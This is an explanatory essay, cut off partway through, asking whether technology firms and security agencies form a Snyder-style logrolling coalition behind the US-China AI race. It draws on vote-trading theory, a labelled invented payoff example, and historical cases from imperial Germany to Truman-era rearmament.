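# Do technology firms and security agencies form a logrolling coalition behind the AI race?

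## What is the theory that coalitions trading favours cause overexpansion?

In the study of international relations, overexpansion is aggressive policy that a state pursues past the point where it does the state more harm than good. The American political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that great powers overexpand when domestic groups, each with a narrow aim, trade support for one another's programmes and then defend the combined programme as necessary for the nation's survival. Snyder tested the idea on five industrial powers: Germany in the early twentieth century, Japan between the world wars, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union after the Second World War and the United States during the Cold War.

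The same suspicion arises about artificial intelligence, because several groups in the United States can gain from a policy of outrunning China in AI. They include AI developers (companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), chipmakers and the defence industry. They also include the security agencies, meaning the defence department, the armed services, the intelligence agencies and the officials who run export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries). Chinese firms and agencies can likewise gain from a policy of outrunning the United States. Few writers on AI mention Snyder, though.

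### The puzzle and the two-step answer

Snyder was puzzled that rich, advanced states with a great deal to lose started fights in which they sacrificed lives and money and sometimes risked their own survival. In the worst cases, Snyder writes, states kept believing that expansion would make them safer despite overwhelming evidence that it was doing the opposite. This is harder to explain than a single bad gamble, since any government can misjudge a rival. Much of the evidence was self-encirclement, in which a state provokes others to arm or combine against it. The United States and the Soviet Union also overreached, but they learned more readily from the reactions they provoked.

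His explanation begins with parochial interests, which are what one firm, industry or agency gains from a policy, as distinct from what the country gains. Some groups profit from colonies, others from military spending, and others from autarky, an economy that can do without foreign supplies. These groups logroll, meaning each backs another's programme in return for support for its own. This is ordinary politics, and legislatures pass farm bills the same way.

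The partners then have to justify the result. A steelmaker cannot justify a fleet to the public by saying it wants the orders, but all the partners can argue that the state will be safe only if it expands. Snyder calls this the central myth of empire. A strategic myth, in this sense, is an exaggerated claim that expansion brings security, which a coalition uses to justify its programmes. In Snyder's scheme, the myth is the direct cause of the aggression, and it originates in the coalition.

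Calling a security argument a "myth" implies that it is exaggerated, which has to be shown separately from the fact that the argument serves somebody's interest. Shipbuilders, for example, profit from a fleet whether or not their country needs one.

### Three families of strategic myth

Snyder sorts the supporting arguments into three families. One is that gains and losses accumulate, so each conquest supplies the means for the next and each small defeat leads to a larger one. His best example is Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile that Britain feared a handful of French explorers might claim in 1898. The fear was that the French would dam the river, Egypt's economy would fail, a revolt would cost Britain the Suez Canal, the navy would lose its route to India, India would mutiny, and the British economy would collapse. Snyder finds no step in this argument sound, but it still brought Britain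 and France close to war.

Another family holds that the attacker has the advantage, so the best defence is to strike first, or at least before a rising rival gets stronger. In *Imperial Temptations* (2003), an essay against preventive war in Iraq, Snyder cites Alfred von Schlieffen, the general behind Germany's plan for a quick victory over France. Schlieffen used to say that an army too weak to attack the enemy's whole force should attack part of it. Snyder objects that weaker sides normally stay on the defensive, and with good reason, because holding ground is usually easier than taking it.

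The remaining family is the belief that threats work, because opponents will back down and bystanders will side with whichever state looks strongest. Before the First World War, German leaders provoked a crisis over Morocco to show France that its friends would desert it. Instead, Britain stood by France, and the countries opposing Germany drew closer together. Under the balance of power, states ordinarily combine against whichever one most threatens them, which is the opposite of what believers in threats expect.

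The "paper tiger", an image of the enemy as both deadly and weak, comes from the same faith. Japanese militarists held that the United States was so aggressive that Japan needed an empire to survive it, but so irresolute that one sharp blow at Pearl Harbor would deter it from fighting. The contradiction is useful to anyone who wants a war, because the enemy has to seem threatening enough to make an attack urgent and weak enough to be beaten without heavy losses.

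By 2003 Snyder had expanded the list to eight themes, and the last, which he calls "no tradeoffs", bears most directly on coalitions. Advocates of expansion usually claim all at once that the enemy is implacable, that victory will be easy, that allies will fall in line and that the conquered will be grateful. Snyder takes this as a sign of "ex post facto justification rather than serious strategic assessment", because real choices seldom have every consideration on one side. Logrolling would produce this pattern, though that inference goes a little beyond his text. Each partner brings the argument for its own programme, and nobody in the coalition has a motive to point out that the arguments conflict.

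### Why narrow groups win, and why they come to believe

Part of the explanation is that a few groups get most of the benefits of such programmes, while the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a fleet costs each of fifty million taxpayers two dollars and brings a hundred million dollars to a few shipyards and steelworks. A taxpayer who gave up a day's wages to oppose it would lose more than the two dollars she might save, while the steelworks can afford to pay people to argue for it all year.

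Narrow groups may also control what everyone else knows. Snyder recounts that the directors of the Krupp steelworks subsidised Germany's Navy League, a belligerent pressure group. The German army and navy kept secret the internal documents that showed serious flaws in their offensive plans, so civilians lacked the information to dispute the public version. In Japan, a civilian planning board pointed out contradictions in the militarists' thinking, and the government fired its experts. Security policy is prone to this sort of control because the people who know most about a threat often work for organisations whose funding depends on it.

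The politicians who hold the coalition together also repeat the myths. Snyder notes that the statesmen who tried to reconcile the partners' competing programmes used the same strategic arguments as the groups themselves. A politician who judged every programme on its merits would have to refuse some partner and might lose that partner's support. If he uses an argument broad enough to justify every programme, he doesn't have to refuse anyone.

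Some of the elites who promote expansion knowingly mislead the public, at least at first. Snyder says Kaiser Wilhelm's ministers consciously manipulated their audiences, who believed what they were told. The next generation of officials grows up among those audiences. Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, uses the term "blowback" for the way people and institutions come to believe the propaganda they spread. A leader who then wants to retreat has to argue against what the public and his own colleagues sincerely believe. In several of Snyder's cases, the elites who had promoted expansion lost power sooner because of it.

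Blowback makes the theory harder to test, because both cynical and sincere advocates count in its favour. Knowing whether today's officials believe what they say therefore settles very little. It is more useful to find out who first made the claim, what they stood to gain at the time, and what they said in private.

Snyder does not attribute every outbreak of strategic myths to logrolling. He writes that the unstable governments after the French Revolution exaggerated foreign threats simply to stay popular. On Iraq, he pointed to Cold War habits of speech, fear after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the temptation of unmatched power. He dismissed the suspicion that the Bush administration had timed the crisis for the 2002 elections. A country's debate can therefore be full of strategic myths that no logrolling coalition put there, so a claim that groups traded favours needs separate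 evidence.

### Which political systems overexpand

Snyder expects overexpansion to be worst in a cartelized system, where a few concentrated interest groups share control of policy. Each group is strong enough to demand favours in return for its support, but bears too little of the total burden of expansion to want restraint.

Snyder links such systems to late industrialization. A country that industrializes late does so abruptly, with large plants in heavy industry that banks finance and cartels organise. In a passage from the book reproduced in a blog post, *Quote of the day* (2013), he argues that this concentrates economic power in few hands, and that because the owners cannot move their investments, their interests stay fixed as well. A steelmaker who has invested heavily in blast furnaces, for example, will fight for the steel industry whatever happens to the rest of the economy. Mass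 political movements meanwhile appear before liberal institutions have taken hold. In Germany, Snyder's model case, landowners got tariffs that antagonised Russia, industry and the navy got a fleet that antagonised Britain, and the army got a war plan that antagonised nearly everyone else.

Robert Kelly, a scholar of international relations, interprets the theory in Duck of Minerva's *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)* (2012). On his reading, late developers end up with enough democracy for interest groups to matter, but too few groups to cancel one another out. Kelly also complains that the theory has "almost too many moving parts" and notes that, by Snyder's own admission, it cannot explain empires from before the industrial age.

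A unitary system has one ruler or one tight ruling committee. Kelly's example from the book is the Soviet Union, which industrialized later still, under leaders who could discipline their factions. Logrolling should do less damage in such a system, because whoever rules has to deal with all the consequences. A lone dictator is riskier than a committee, however, because nobody can correct the dictator's mistakes.

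Democratic systems, which Snyder associates with early industrializers such as Britain and the United States, contain many groups, and the voters who pay for expansion can punish leaders for it. He does not expect democracies to avoid overexpansion entirely. Looking back in *Realist-Liberal Divide?* (2012), he wrote that all great powers tend to seek security through expansion, but that democratic ones tend "to learn fairly quickly to pull back".

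China is hard to classify. In 2012 Kelly classed it as a late developer, arguing that Deng Xiaoping had worked with interest groups as a coalition broker and that his successors had found them increasingly hard to control. Susan Shirk, a specialist on Chinese politics, told China Leadership Monitor that *Myths of Empire* had inspired her account of the years under Hu Jintao, when a collective leadership ran the country. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of her book *Overreach*, members of the party's top committee pushed the interests of their own portfolios in that period and gave little thought to the harm to China's standing abroad. This closely matches Snyder's description of cartelized politics.

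Shirk finds that overreach continued after Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands, although on the simplest reading of the theory it should have eased. Officials now compete to take Xi's wishes further than he intended, and they don't dare report the harm. She told UC San Diego that the Chinese system causes overreach under both collective and concentrated leadership. Her account supports Snyder on logrolling under a weak centre, but supports him on unitary systems only with the proviso about lone dictators. It also means that overreach in today's China, in AI or anything else, need not come from a coalition.

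Snyder expects overexpansion to be mildest in political systems like that of the United States, but he counts American Cold War policy among his cases, so the theory can still apply. It would be most persuasive as an account of American AI policy if a few groups had come to dominate that field within an otherwise open political system.

### The rival explanations: realism and misperception

Snyder tested his theory against two others. One was realism, the tradition that explains foreign policy by the distribution of power among states. It holds that states expand because their situation calls for it. No world government protects them, security is scarce, and a state that lets a rival get ahead may suffer for it later. On this view, an aggressive policy that ends in disaster may still have been a reasonable risk. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues against Snyder that Germany's decision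 to go to war in 1914 was "a calculated risk" that nearly succeeded. A commenter on *Quote of the day* relays this argument but finds it rather unconvincing.

Snyder calls his position "defensive realism". He accepts that states seek security in a dangerous world, but he thinks aggression usually fails because it provokes resistance. If expansion rarely succeeds, the international situation cannot explain why states keep attempting it, so he looks for the reason in domestic politics. He and Mearsheimer disagree largely about how often expansion succeeds.

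The misperception explanation is that leaders make honest errors, which can happen even if nobody profits from them. They reason from a few vivid episodes in their own past, or they mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to attack. For example, American officials who came of age with the memory of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, may see every later adversary as another Hitler.

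The three explanations predict different evidence. If realism is right, almost any government in the same position would act similarly, and policy should ease when the threat does. If leaders are honestly mistaken, their errors need not follow anyone's financial interests, and strong enough evidence should eventually correct them. If a logrolling coalition is responsible, beliefs about the threat should follow interests, the programmes should survive even as the arguments for them change, and correction should come late because every partner's share depends on the bargain.

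Real cases are unlikely to be so clear-cut. A coalition can exaggerate a real threat, and blowback means that people may come to sincerely believe false claims first made to sell a policy. The practical question is how much of a policy would remain if nobody profited from it.

### What counts as expansion in AI

Snyder's theory concerns armies, fleets and colonies. In a note to *Imperial Temptations*, he defined empire broadly enough to cover influence as well as land, but he kept force in the definition. In *Myths of Empire and Strategies of Hegemony* (2005), he again tied the myths to "security through military expansion". Most AI policy involves no force, so applying the theory to it means replacing conquest with something else a state can expand in the hope of becoming safer. Snyder did not make that substitution himself.

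The natural candidate is a state's power in AI. Expansionist AI policy is then policy that seeks security by enlarging a state's own AI power, spreading its technology abroad, putting it to military use and denying rivals the means to compete. This would include public money for data centres when a government defends it on security grounds, deals that bring foreign governments onto American or Chinese systems, military contracts for AI developers, and export controls. Denying rivals the means to compete counts because power is relative, so a government that halves its rival's supply of chips moves ahead without building anything. "Expansionist" is used here as a neutral description of a policy's aim. Such policy becomes overexpansion only when it does the state more harm than good.

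OpenAI makes a serious argument for treating AI power as a source of national strength comparable to territory. Its paper on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer. Its makers meant it for merchant shipping, but it also let navies fix their longitude precisely, and European fleets could soon threaten countries that had been safe from them. The paper also suggests that general AI models may matter more for security than specialised ones. OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the conclusion may be correct.

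Many advocates of expansionist AI policy rely on the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one side will win decisively. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) refers to "the country that wins the AI race", as though one country will win. Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, described it in November 2025 as "the most consequential tech race since the dawn of the nuclear age". Scholars of war and peace use the term too, as in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.) People who describe a race don't always welcome it. The Small Wars Journal essay warns that AI surveillance could push either country towards authoritarianism,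 and Kempe regrets that markets reward speed over international coordination.

The race narrative depends largely on the word "decisively". We can observe that two countries are competing, but that one of them will win for good is a forecast, and this forecast makes haste look worth almost any sacrifice. In Snyder's terms, it is the belief in cumulative gains taken to its limit.

The analogy with empire is weakest here. Snyder could call that belief a myth because conquest so often disappointed: conquered people resisted, neighbouring states grew alarmed, and each new frontier had to be defended. Building a data centre does not require subduing a population. AI systems can also help to write the software and design the chips for their successors, so a lead in AI might compound in a way that holding a fort at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, could not. The argument for expansion could therefore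 be true of AI even though it was false of empire, and a coalition acting out of self-interest could be pushing for the right policy.

The point at which costs overtake benefits is also harder to find for AI. A battleship's only peacetime use is intimidation, whereas the chips and power stations that a government backs in the name of security also serve hospitals and software firms. Snyder also chose wars and rivalries whose outcomes he knew. Nobody yet knows how the contest over AI will end, so any claim that a government has already gone too far has to rest on the costs so far or on a forecast.

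The political half of the theory applies more easily to the AI race. One can ask whether firms and agencies trade support, and whether they exaggerate the danger to do so, over chips as well as over battleships. Self-encirclement also has a plausible counterpart, because a rival that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, and countries that dislike depending on one supplier can turn to its competitor.

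## How can traded favours produce a policy that nobody wants?

Snyder's theory requires that self-interested groups can trade favours and end up with a policy that can hurt all of them. This sounds odd, since people normally trade only if both sides gain. Economists and political scientists have argued over the problem since the 1960s, mostly by studying legislators who trade votes.

### The paradox of vote trading

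Vote trading had a poor reputation until 1962, when James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *The Calculus of Consent*. Miller sums up their case in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting*. A simple majority vote gives someone who hardly cares about a bill the same weight as someone whose livelihood depends on it. Trading lets people give up votes on matters they care little about and gain votes on the ones they care about most.

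*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) says that trading votes benefits every legislator when each gains more from their own project than they lose from the others combined. Suppose three legislators each sponsor a project that brings the sponsor a gain of 5 and each of the other two a loss of 2. Each project would fail by two votes to one if they voted on it alone. If they trade votes and all three projects pass, each legislator gains 5 and loses 4, for a net gain of 1.

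Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, objected that a trade also affects people who take no part in it. In their example, three voters decide on six motions by majority. The numbers are what each voter gains or loses if a motion passes. If it fails, no voter gains or loses anything.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
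| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every motion passes by two votes to one and each voter ends up with 2. But voter 2 only mildly likes X, which voter 3 hates, and voter 3 only mildly likes Y, which voter 2 hates. They swap votes to defeat both motions, and each rises from 2 to 4. Voter 1, who wanted both, falls to −4. Voter 1 then trades with voter 2 to defeat W and Z, which raises voter 1 to −2 and voter 2 to 6 but drops voter 3 to −2. Finally, voters 1 and 3 trade to defeat T and V, so every motion has failed and everyone has 0.

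Each trade leaves the two traders 2 better off apiece and the third voter 6 worse off. Every voter makes two trades and is left out of one, so each gains 4, loses 6 and ends up 2 worse off.

Staying out after the first trade would not have protected voter 1, because voters 2 and 3 could have traded again, on W and V. They would have finished with 5 each and voter 1 with −8. Casella and Macé point out that trading would then have stopped, because no further deal would benefit everyone who had to agree to it.

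Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading can leave everybody worse off. The traders in their example block motions, whereas Snyder's coalitions get programmes adopted. The gains and losses add up the same way in both cases, because two traders can pass projects that a third party hates as easily as they can block projects it wants.

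### Ways out, and why they often fail

Uslaner and Davis (1975), in another article titled *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that giving everyone a veto, by requiring unanimous support for every motion, doesn't remove the paradox. Under that rule, the people who would have to make the trades that benefit the group as a whole don't gain from them, while the person who stays out does. But Uslaner and Davis argued that where trading can benefit everyone, legislators should learn from experience how to escape the paradox.

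Another remedy is a bargain that includes every voter. In Riker and Brams's example, the three voters could agree to undo all their trades and go back to 2 each. Casella and Macé report a more general result: if groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome, and that outcome is never one that every voter would prefer to leave. But not every sequence reaches a stable outcome. Once the three voters are back at 2 each, voters 2 and 3 have the same reason as before to make the first trade. The bargain also includes only people with a vote, so one among arms makers and generals can be good for all of them without being good for taxpayers, who have no vote in it.

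Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook tested the paradox in a laboratory in 1980, with groups of three and five people. In nine of the eighteen trials that allowed binding commitments, the group first traded its way to an outcome that some members could have improved on without hurting the rest. Five of those nine groups later moved to a better one. Without binding commitments, there was little support for the paradox. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) cites the experiment as evidence that the paradox is more than a theoretical curiosity. That's fair, but the bad outcomes often didn't last. If the result carries over to firms and agencies, a logroll written into statutes and long contracts should be harder to correct than one that rests on promises.

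Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes trade favours without a contract, since anyone who breaks a promise can expect to lose the next vote. In experiments that Casella and Macé review, this worked only partly. When people voted on issues one at a time, the early issues got more support than the later ones, so those who had to wait for their favour were less likely to receive it.

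Casella and Macé find that trading votes improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong assumptions. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion without the usual assumption that voters know one another's preferences. In Jones's model, two committee members who swap votes can't tell whether the swap will change either result. Trading usually makes the committee as a whole worse off because it overrides majorities, although it helps a great deal under some patterns of preference. Jones also notes that people whose preferences are hidden have a reason to exaggerate how much every issue matters to them. An agency bargaining over its budget has the same reason to call every programme vital.

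A skilled organiser can produce the bad outcome without any trades between voters. Casella and Macé describe a model by Câmara and Eguia in which three voters each have a project worth 3 to themselves and −2 to each of the others. The voters would reject each project alone, and they would reject all three together because each voter would lose 1. The organiser cuts every project in half and offers three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill gives two voters 0.5 and costs the third 2, so it passes by two votes to one. Together, the bills enact all three projects in full, and each voter loses 1. This organiser resembles the politician who holds one of Snyder's coalitions together, except that Snyder's politician also has to persuade people.

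### An invented example with a foreign rival

These models leave out a foreign power that reacts, which Snyder's theory depends on. In an invented example that includes one, three groups each want a programme worth 6 to its sponsor and nothing to the other two. A rival state responds by arming, which reduces every group's payoff by 1 if one programme runs, 4 if two run and 9 if all three run. The loss rises faster than the number of programmes because a rival might tolerate one but start looking for allies when it faces all three.

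| Programmes running | Cost to every group | Result for each sponsor | Result for each group without a programme | What the latest sponsor gained by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +5 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 | −4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 | (none) | 1 |

If the groups voted on the programmes one at a time, each would lose by two to one, because the two groups that didn't sponsor it would suffer from the rival's reaction and get nothing in return. If they instead agree that each group will control its own programme, each sponsor benefits from going ahead. The first gains 6 and loses 1. The second also gains 6 but adds 3 to its own losses, so it is 3 better off. The third adds 5 to its own losses and is 1 better off. Once all three programmes are running, every group ends up at −3, though they could all have had 0 by doing nothing.

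Two groups could do better by shutting out the third, which would give them +2 each and leave the third with −4. Well-informed groups should therefore prefer a small coalition, which is a problem for a theory about coalitions that include nearly every powerful interest. But a small coalition isn't secure, because the outsider can offer one of the partners slightly better terms to change sides. And in a cartelized system, each group may be strong enough to run its own programme without the others' agreement, so they can't shut it out.

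Suppose the groups now hold a single vote on the whole package. If they judge the rival's reaction correctly, each expects to gain 6 and lose 9, a net −3, and votes no. If they believe the strategic myth that the rival will react only half as strongly as it really will, each expects to lose only 4.5, a net +1.5, and all of them vote yes. They still end up at −3. The package would pass if the groups expected any loss below 6, two-thirds of the true figure.

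That mistake explains why the groups accept the package, but not why they include all three programmes. Even with the costs halved, two groups that shut out the third would expect +4 each, which is better than +1.5. To welcome the third programme for its own sake, they would have to believe that it makes the rival less dangerous, perhaps by frightening the rival into backing down. Snyder found that the coalitions he studied believed threats work, and that belief would give the groups a reason to welcome the third programme.

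The groups may also judge the rival correctly. Suppose they do, but taxpayers and soldiers bear half of the cost. Each group's share of the cost is then 4.5, so it gains 1.5 and has no reason to regret the bargain. The groups have to mislead only the taxpayers and soldiers. So a logroll can harm a country while every partner in it prospers, and a partner's profits are not evidence that the policy is sound.

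### Shared interests, lobbying and capture

Many political alliances involve no trade. If a chipmaker and an electricity company both want more data centres, they can campaign together out of shared interest, without either doing the other a favour. Lobbying by a single industry is not logrolling either. When a steel industry wins a tariff through donations and persuasion, nobody has to back a second programme in return.

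Capture concerns the relation between an agency and the industry it regulates. The scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, as reported in The Regulatory Review, say that an industry captures regulation when its intent and action repeatedly turn the rules away from the public interest and towards the industry's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which warns that fast innovation and scarce expertise make AI regulation easy to capture, cites a broader definition that covers special interests' influence on any kind of state intervention. By that definition, a logroll is one kind of capture. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates a captured agency, which serves one industry, from an agency in a logroll, which has its own programme and gets something for it. The two can occur together if a captured agency joins a wider bargain.

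Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily, and the same warning applies to logrolls. They cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one interested man expected. A memo in which a lobbyist hopes for a favour from a ministry would be equally weak evidence of a logroll.

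Specialists use "logrolling" in different senses. Miller reserves the word for a majority that combines to impose a package on everyone else, and uses "vote trading" for exchanges among people who may be too few to decide the result. Snyder's coalitions are closer to Miller's logrolling, since they have to be strong enough to set policy.

### Four marks of a logroll

Direct proof of a trade is rare. Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, observe that legislators on both sides of a deal want to keep it secret, so researchers have to infer it. Often there is no explicit deal. Uslaner and Davis quote a senior House member who was willing to trade votes but called the practice "more a matter of good will" than of specific trades.

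Irwin and Kroszner (1996), in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, show how such an inference can work. The final vote on this 1930 American tariff law split along party lines, and other scholars had attributed it to party. Irwin and Kroszner instead examined Senate votes on individual goods. They estimated how closely each senator's votes followed the interests of producers at home, and found groups of senators with otherwise unrelated interests who voted together to raise one another's tariffs.

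Firms and agencies don't leave a clear record of votes, so researchers can't simply repeat this method on AI policy. The theory still implies four signs an observer could look for, although none of these scholars lists them in this form.

1. The groups want different things. If each of them would have chosen the same policy on its own, a shared interest explains the alliance and there is nothing to trade.

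2. Each group supports something it would otherwise oppose or ignore. The best evidence is support that costs the supporter something, such as a chipmaker endorsing export controls that reduce its sales while the officials who run the controls back its subsidy. An earlier record of opposition would strengthen the case. The support must also make a difference. In the laboratory, Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, found that people's final holdings of votes matched the theory well, but Casella and Macé note that many trades in such an experiment involved votes that could not change any result.

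3. The total exceeds what any one group sought. Riker and Brams cite E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs, in which legislators set out to protect a few deserving industries and ended up protecting so many as to "destroy the logic and sense of the policy". A large total is weak evidence by itself, because a country facing a serious threat may need several programmes at once.

4. A shared justification hides the cost. Partners with different aims all give the same reason for their programmes, and that reason leaves out or plays down what the rival will do in response. Finding the common argument is easy. The harder part is to compare it with an estimate of the rival's reaction from someone with no programme to defend, because groups with different interests will also give the same reason when the reason is true.

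## How well does the theory explain the cases it was built on?

In Snyder's model case, Germany satisfied several powerful groups at home and by 1914 faced Russia, France and Britain at once.

### Germany's three programmes

The Junkers, noble families with large estates in eastern Prussia, grew grain, which foreign farmers could sell at lower prices. They wanted high tariffs and had the political power to get them. Russia relied heavily on grain exports, so tariffs that protected the Junkers hurt its landowners and treasury.

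Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet. The navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to building one for the North Sea, where its obvious opponent was Britain. A commenter on *Quote of the day* lists other reasons the fleet appealed to the government. It gave steelmakers work during a downturn, pleased nationalist middle-class voters and might win shipyard workers in Hamburg and Kiel away from the socialists. It also kept military spending up without enlarging the army, which would have meant commissioning officers from outside the usual families. When critics warned that Britain could respond in ways that left Germany worse off, officials described the programme in a way that let them deny it was aimed at Britain.

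The army wanted a plan for quick and total victory. Expecting to fight on two fronts, the general staff planned to defeat France within weeks and then turn east. The route ran through Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to protect. Under this plan, a war with Russia over the Balkans would begin with an attack on France and probably bring in Britain. Snyder blames the army's independence, which let it plan without considering diplomacy.

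The best evidence of a trade concerns the tariffs and the fleet. Many Junkers disliked the fleet, which was expensive and enriched their industrial rivals, while industrialists had little reason to want their workers to pay more for bread. Yet the Junkers' party voted for the ships, and in 1902 parliament raised the grain tariffs. The historian Eckart Kehr described this as a bargain as early as 1930. The army fits the theory less well. Its war plan needed no votes, so the army did not have to offer anyone anything in return.

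Another problem is that the bargain explains why Britain joined Germany's opponents much better than it explains why France and Russia were already allies. French hostility to Germany dated from 1871, when Germany took Alsace and Lorraine, and France allied with Russia in 1894, before either the navy laws or the 1902 tariff. Earlier grain tariffs may have helped push Russia towards France.

The same commenter doubts that narrow interests can explain a decision for war, because Germany's leaders knew that defeat would probably bring revolution, and no tariff was worth that risk. The commenter argues instead that the leaders dreaded sharing power with the lower classes, and that this fear shaped all their other judgments. Snyder's account partly allows for this, since he says heavy industry used its influence to block an alliance between workers and exporting firms.

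### Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union

The main partners in Japan's coalition were the army and the navy. The army wanted territory on the Asian mainland and prepared to fight the Soviet Union. The navy wanted to move south, towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and to build a fleet that could face the United States. In 1936 the government adopted both aims instead of choosing between them. Japan therefore gives the theory a case in which the coalition consisted largely of state agencies, with firms and voters in minor roles.

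Realists can point out that Japan had very little oil of its own. In *Is realism dead?*, a review of Snyder's book and two others, Kapstein (1995) cites historians on Japan's economic dependence and the military strategy that went with it. A country whose fuel supply foreigners can cut off has a reason to seize oil fields, whether or not groups at home are trading favours. But the United States cut off the oil in 1941 in response to Japan's expansion. Snyder describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as an attempt to break out of an encirclement that Japan feared while it was already stuck in a war in China.

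Victorian Britain is the contrasting case, a great power that stopped expanding. It had expanded for much of the century, often because each conquest brought a new frontier to defend. After Britain took what is now Pakistan, it faced trouble in Afghanistan. Around 1900, a war in South Africa was draining the treasury while other European powers challenged the navy. British leaders settled their disputes with France and Russia so that they could concentrate on Germany. Snyder credits democracy with this ability to learn. A realist would say that Britain adjusted because Germany had become the main danger, so the British retreat fits both theories.

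Snyder's theory explains the Soviet Union less well. Stalin could overrule any faction, while his successors had to keep the military, heavy industry and party ideologues satisfied, so logrolling should have done more damage after his death in 1953. But Soviet conduct had alarmed the West well before then. In March 1949, after the first Berlin crisis, Winston Churchill asked why the Soviets had spent three years acting so as to "unite the free world against them". Stalin was in full control during those years. Snyder can answer that a lone dictator is dangerous because nobody corrects him, but then the coalition doesn't explain the self-encirclement.

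### The American bargain over Europe and Asia

The United States in the early Cold War is the closest precedent for a logroll in an open political system. One group of politicians, officials and internationally minded businesses put Europe first and wanted American money, and later American troops, to protect Western Europe from the Soviet Union. Another group, mostly Republicans and strongest in the Midwest and West, put Asia first. They distrusted expensive promises to Europe and wanted to support the Chinese Nationalists against the Communists.

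In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder argued that the country ended up with both programmes because neither group could easily win approval for its own alone. Both groups justified their programmes by saying that communism was a single threat and that a loss anywhere would lead to losses everywhere. President Truman had used similar language in 1947 to get aid for Greece and Turkey through a Republican Congress. After saying that the United States must help free peoples resist subjugation, he could not easily explain why China was an exception.

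The outcome was global containment, a commitment to oppose communism on every front. By the spring of 1951 the United States was fighting in Korea, its navy was guarding Taiwan, and more of its soldiers were heading to Europe. Officials who put Europe first had not planned for the commitments in Asia, and leading Republicans fought the decision to send the troops to Europe. The policy later extended to Vietnam. Snyder recounts that American leaders believed defeat there would discredit their promises to Taiwan, Japan and Berlin. He thinks the defeat hurt American credibility mainly because Americans had said so often that it would.

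A realist would say that events abroad forced the change. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and in October the victorious Communists proclaimed the People's Republic of China. In April 1950 officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote NSC 68, a report to the National Security Council that called for rapid rearmament. North Korea invaded the South in June, and American military spending rose sharply.

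*Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997) checks this account against the order of decisions. The budget director proposed military cuts in July 1949. Truman approved them on September 30, a week after announcing the Soviet test, and the budget he sent to Congress in January 1950 still contained nearly all of them. Officials had also long expected the Nationalists in China to collapse. In February 1949, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told the council that "the house appeared to be falling down" and that little could be done until it had.

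Fordham also finds that the advocates of rearmament had made up their minds before the shocks. Nitze became worried in the spring of 1949, when he and European officials estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion. The chairman of Truman's economic advisers told the council that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". Both men knew about the Soviet threat but disagreed about what to give up to counter it.

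*NSC-68*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, gives the shocks more weight. In early 1950 Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. His growing concern is compatible with Fordham's evidence if the shocks alarmed him but did not persuade the people who controlled the budget.

Fordham argues that Truman had decided on some rearmament before the Korean War. In May 1950 White House staff were preparing a major speech based on NSC 68, and on June 16, nine days before the invasion, Averell Harriman took up a post that included coordinating the programme. This evidence is good, but it doesn't show how large a build-up Truman had in mind. He told budget officials in May that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". Domestic politics may have produced a modest increase that the war then made enormous.

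Fordham's *Building the Cold War Consensus* provides the best evidence of a trade. It combines statistics on the economic sources of support for Truman's foreign policy with a history of the period. The military budget more than tripled in 1950, while plans for a national health care system disappeared from the agenda. Fordham argues that the two were connected. In this account, the administration won support for its foreign policy by sacrificing much of its social programme and accepting a campaign against radicals in the unions. Without these concessions, businesses that sold mainly at home and worried about labour costs would have opposed the policy.

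This differs from the bargain Snyder described because only one side got a form of expansion, which was rearmament. The other got conservative policy at home. A search limited to groups with foreign or military programmes would miss this bargain.

Two other accounts explain parts of the same policy without logrolling. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that Truman prolonged a limited conflict with the Chinese Communists because it helped him win public support for containing the Soviet Union. In this account, Truman had his own strategy and manipulated the public into supporting it.

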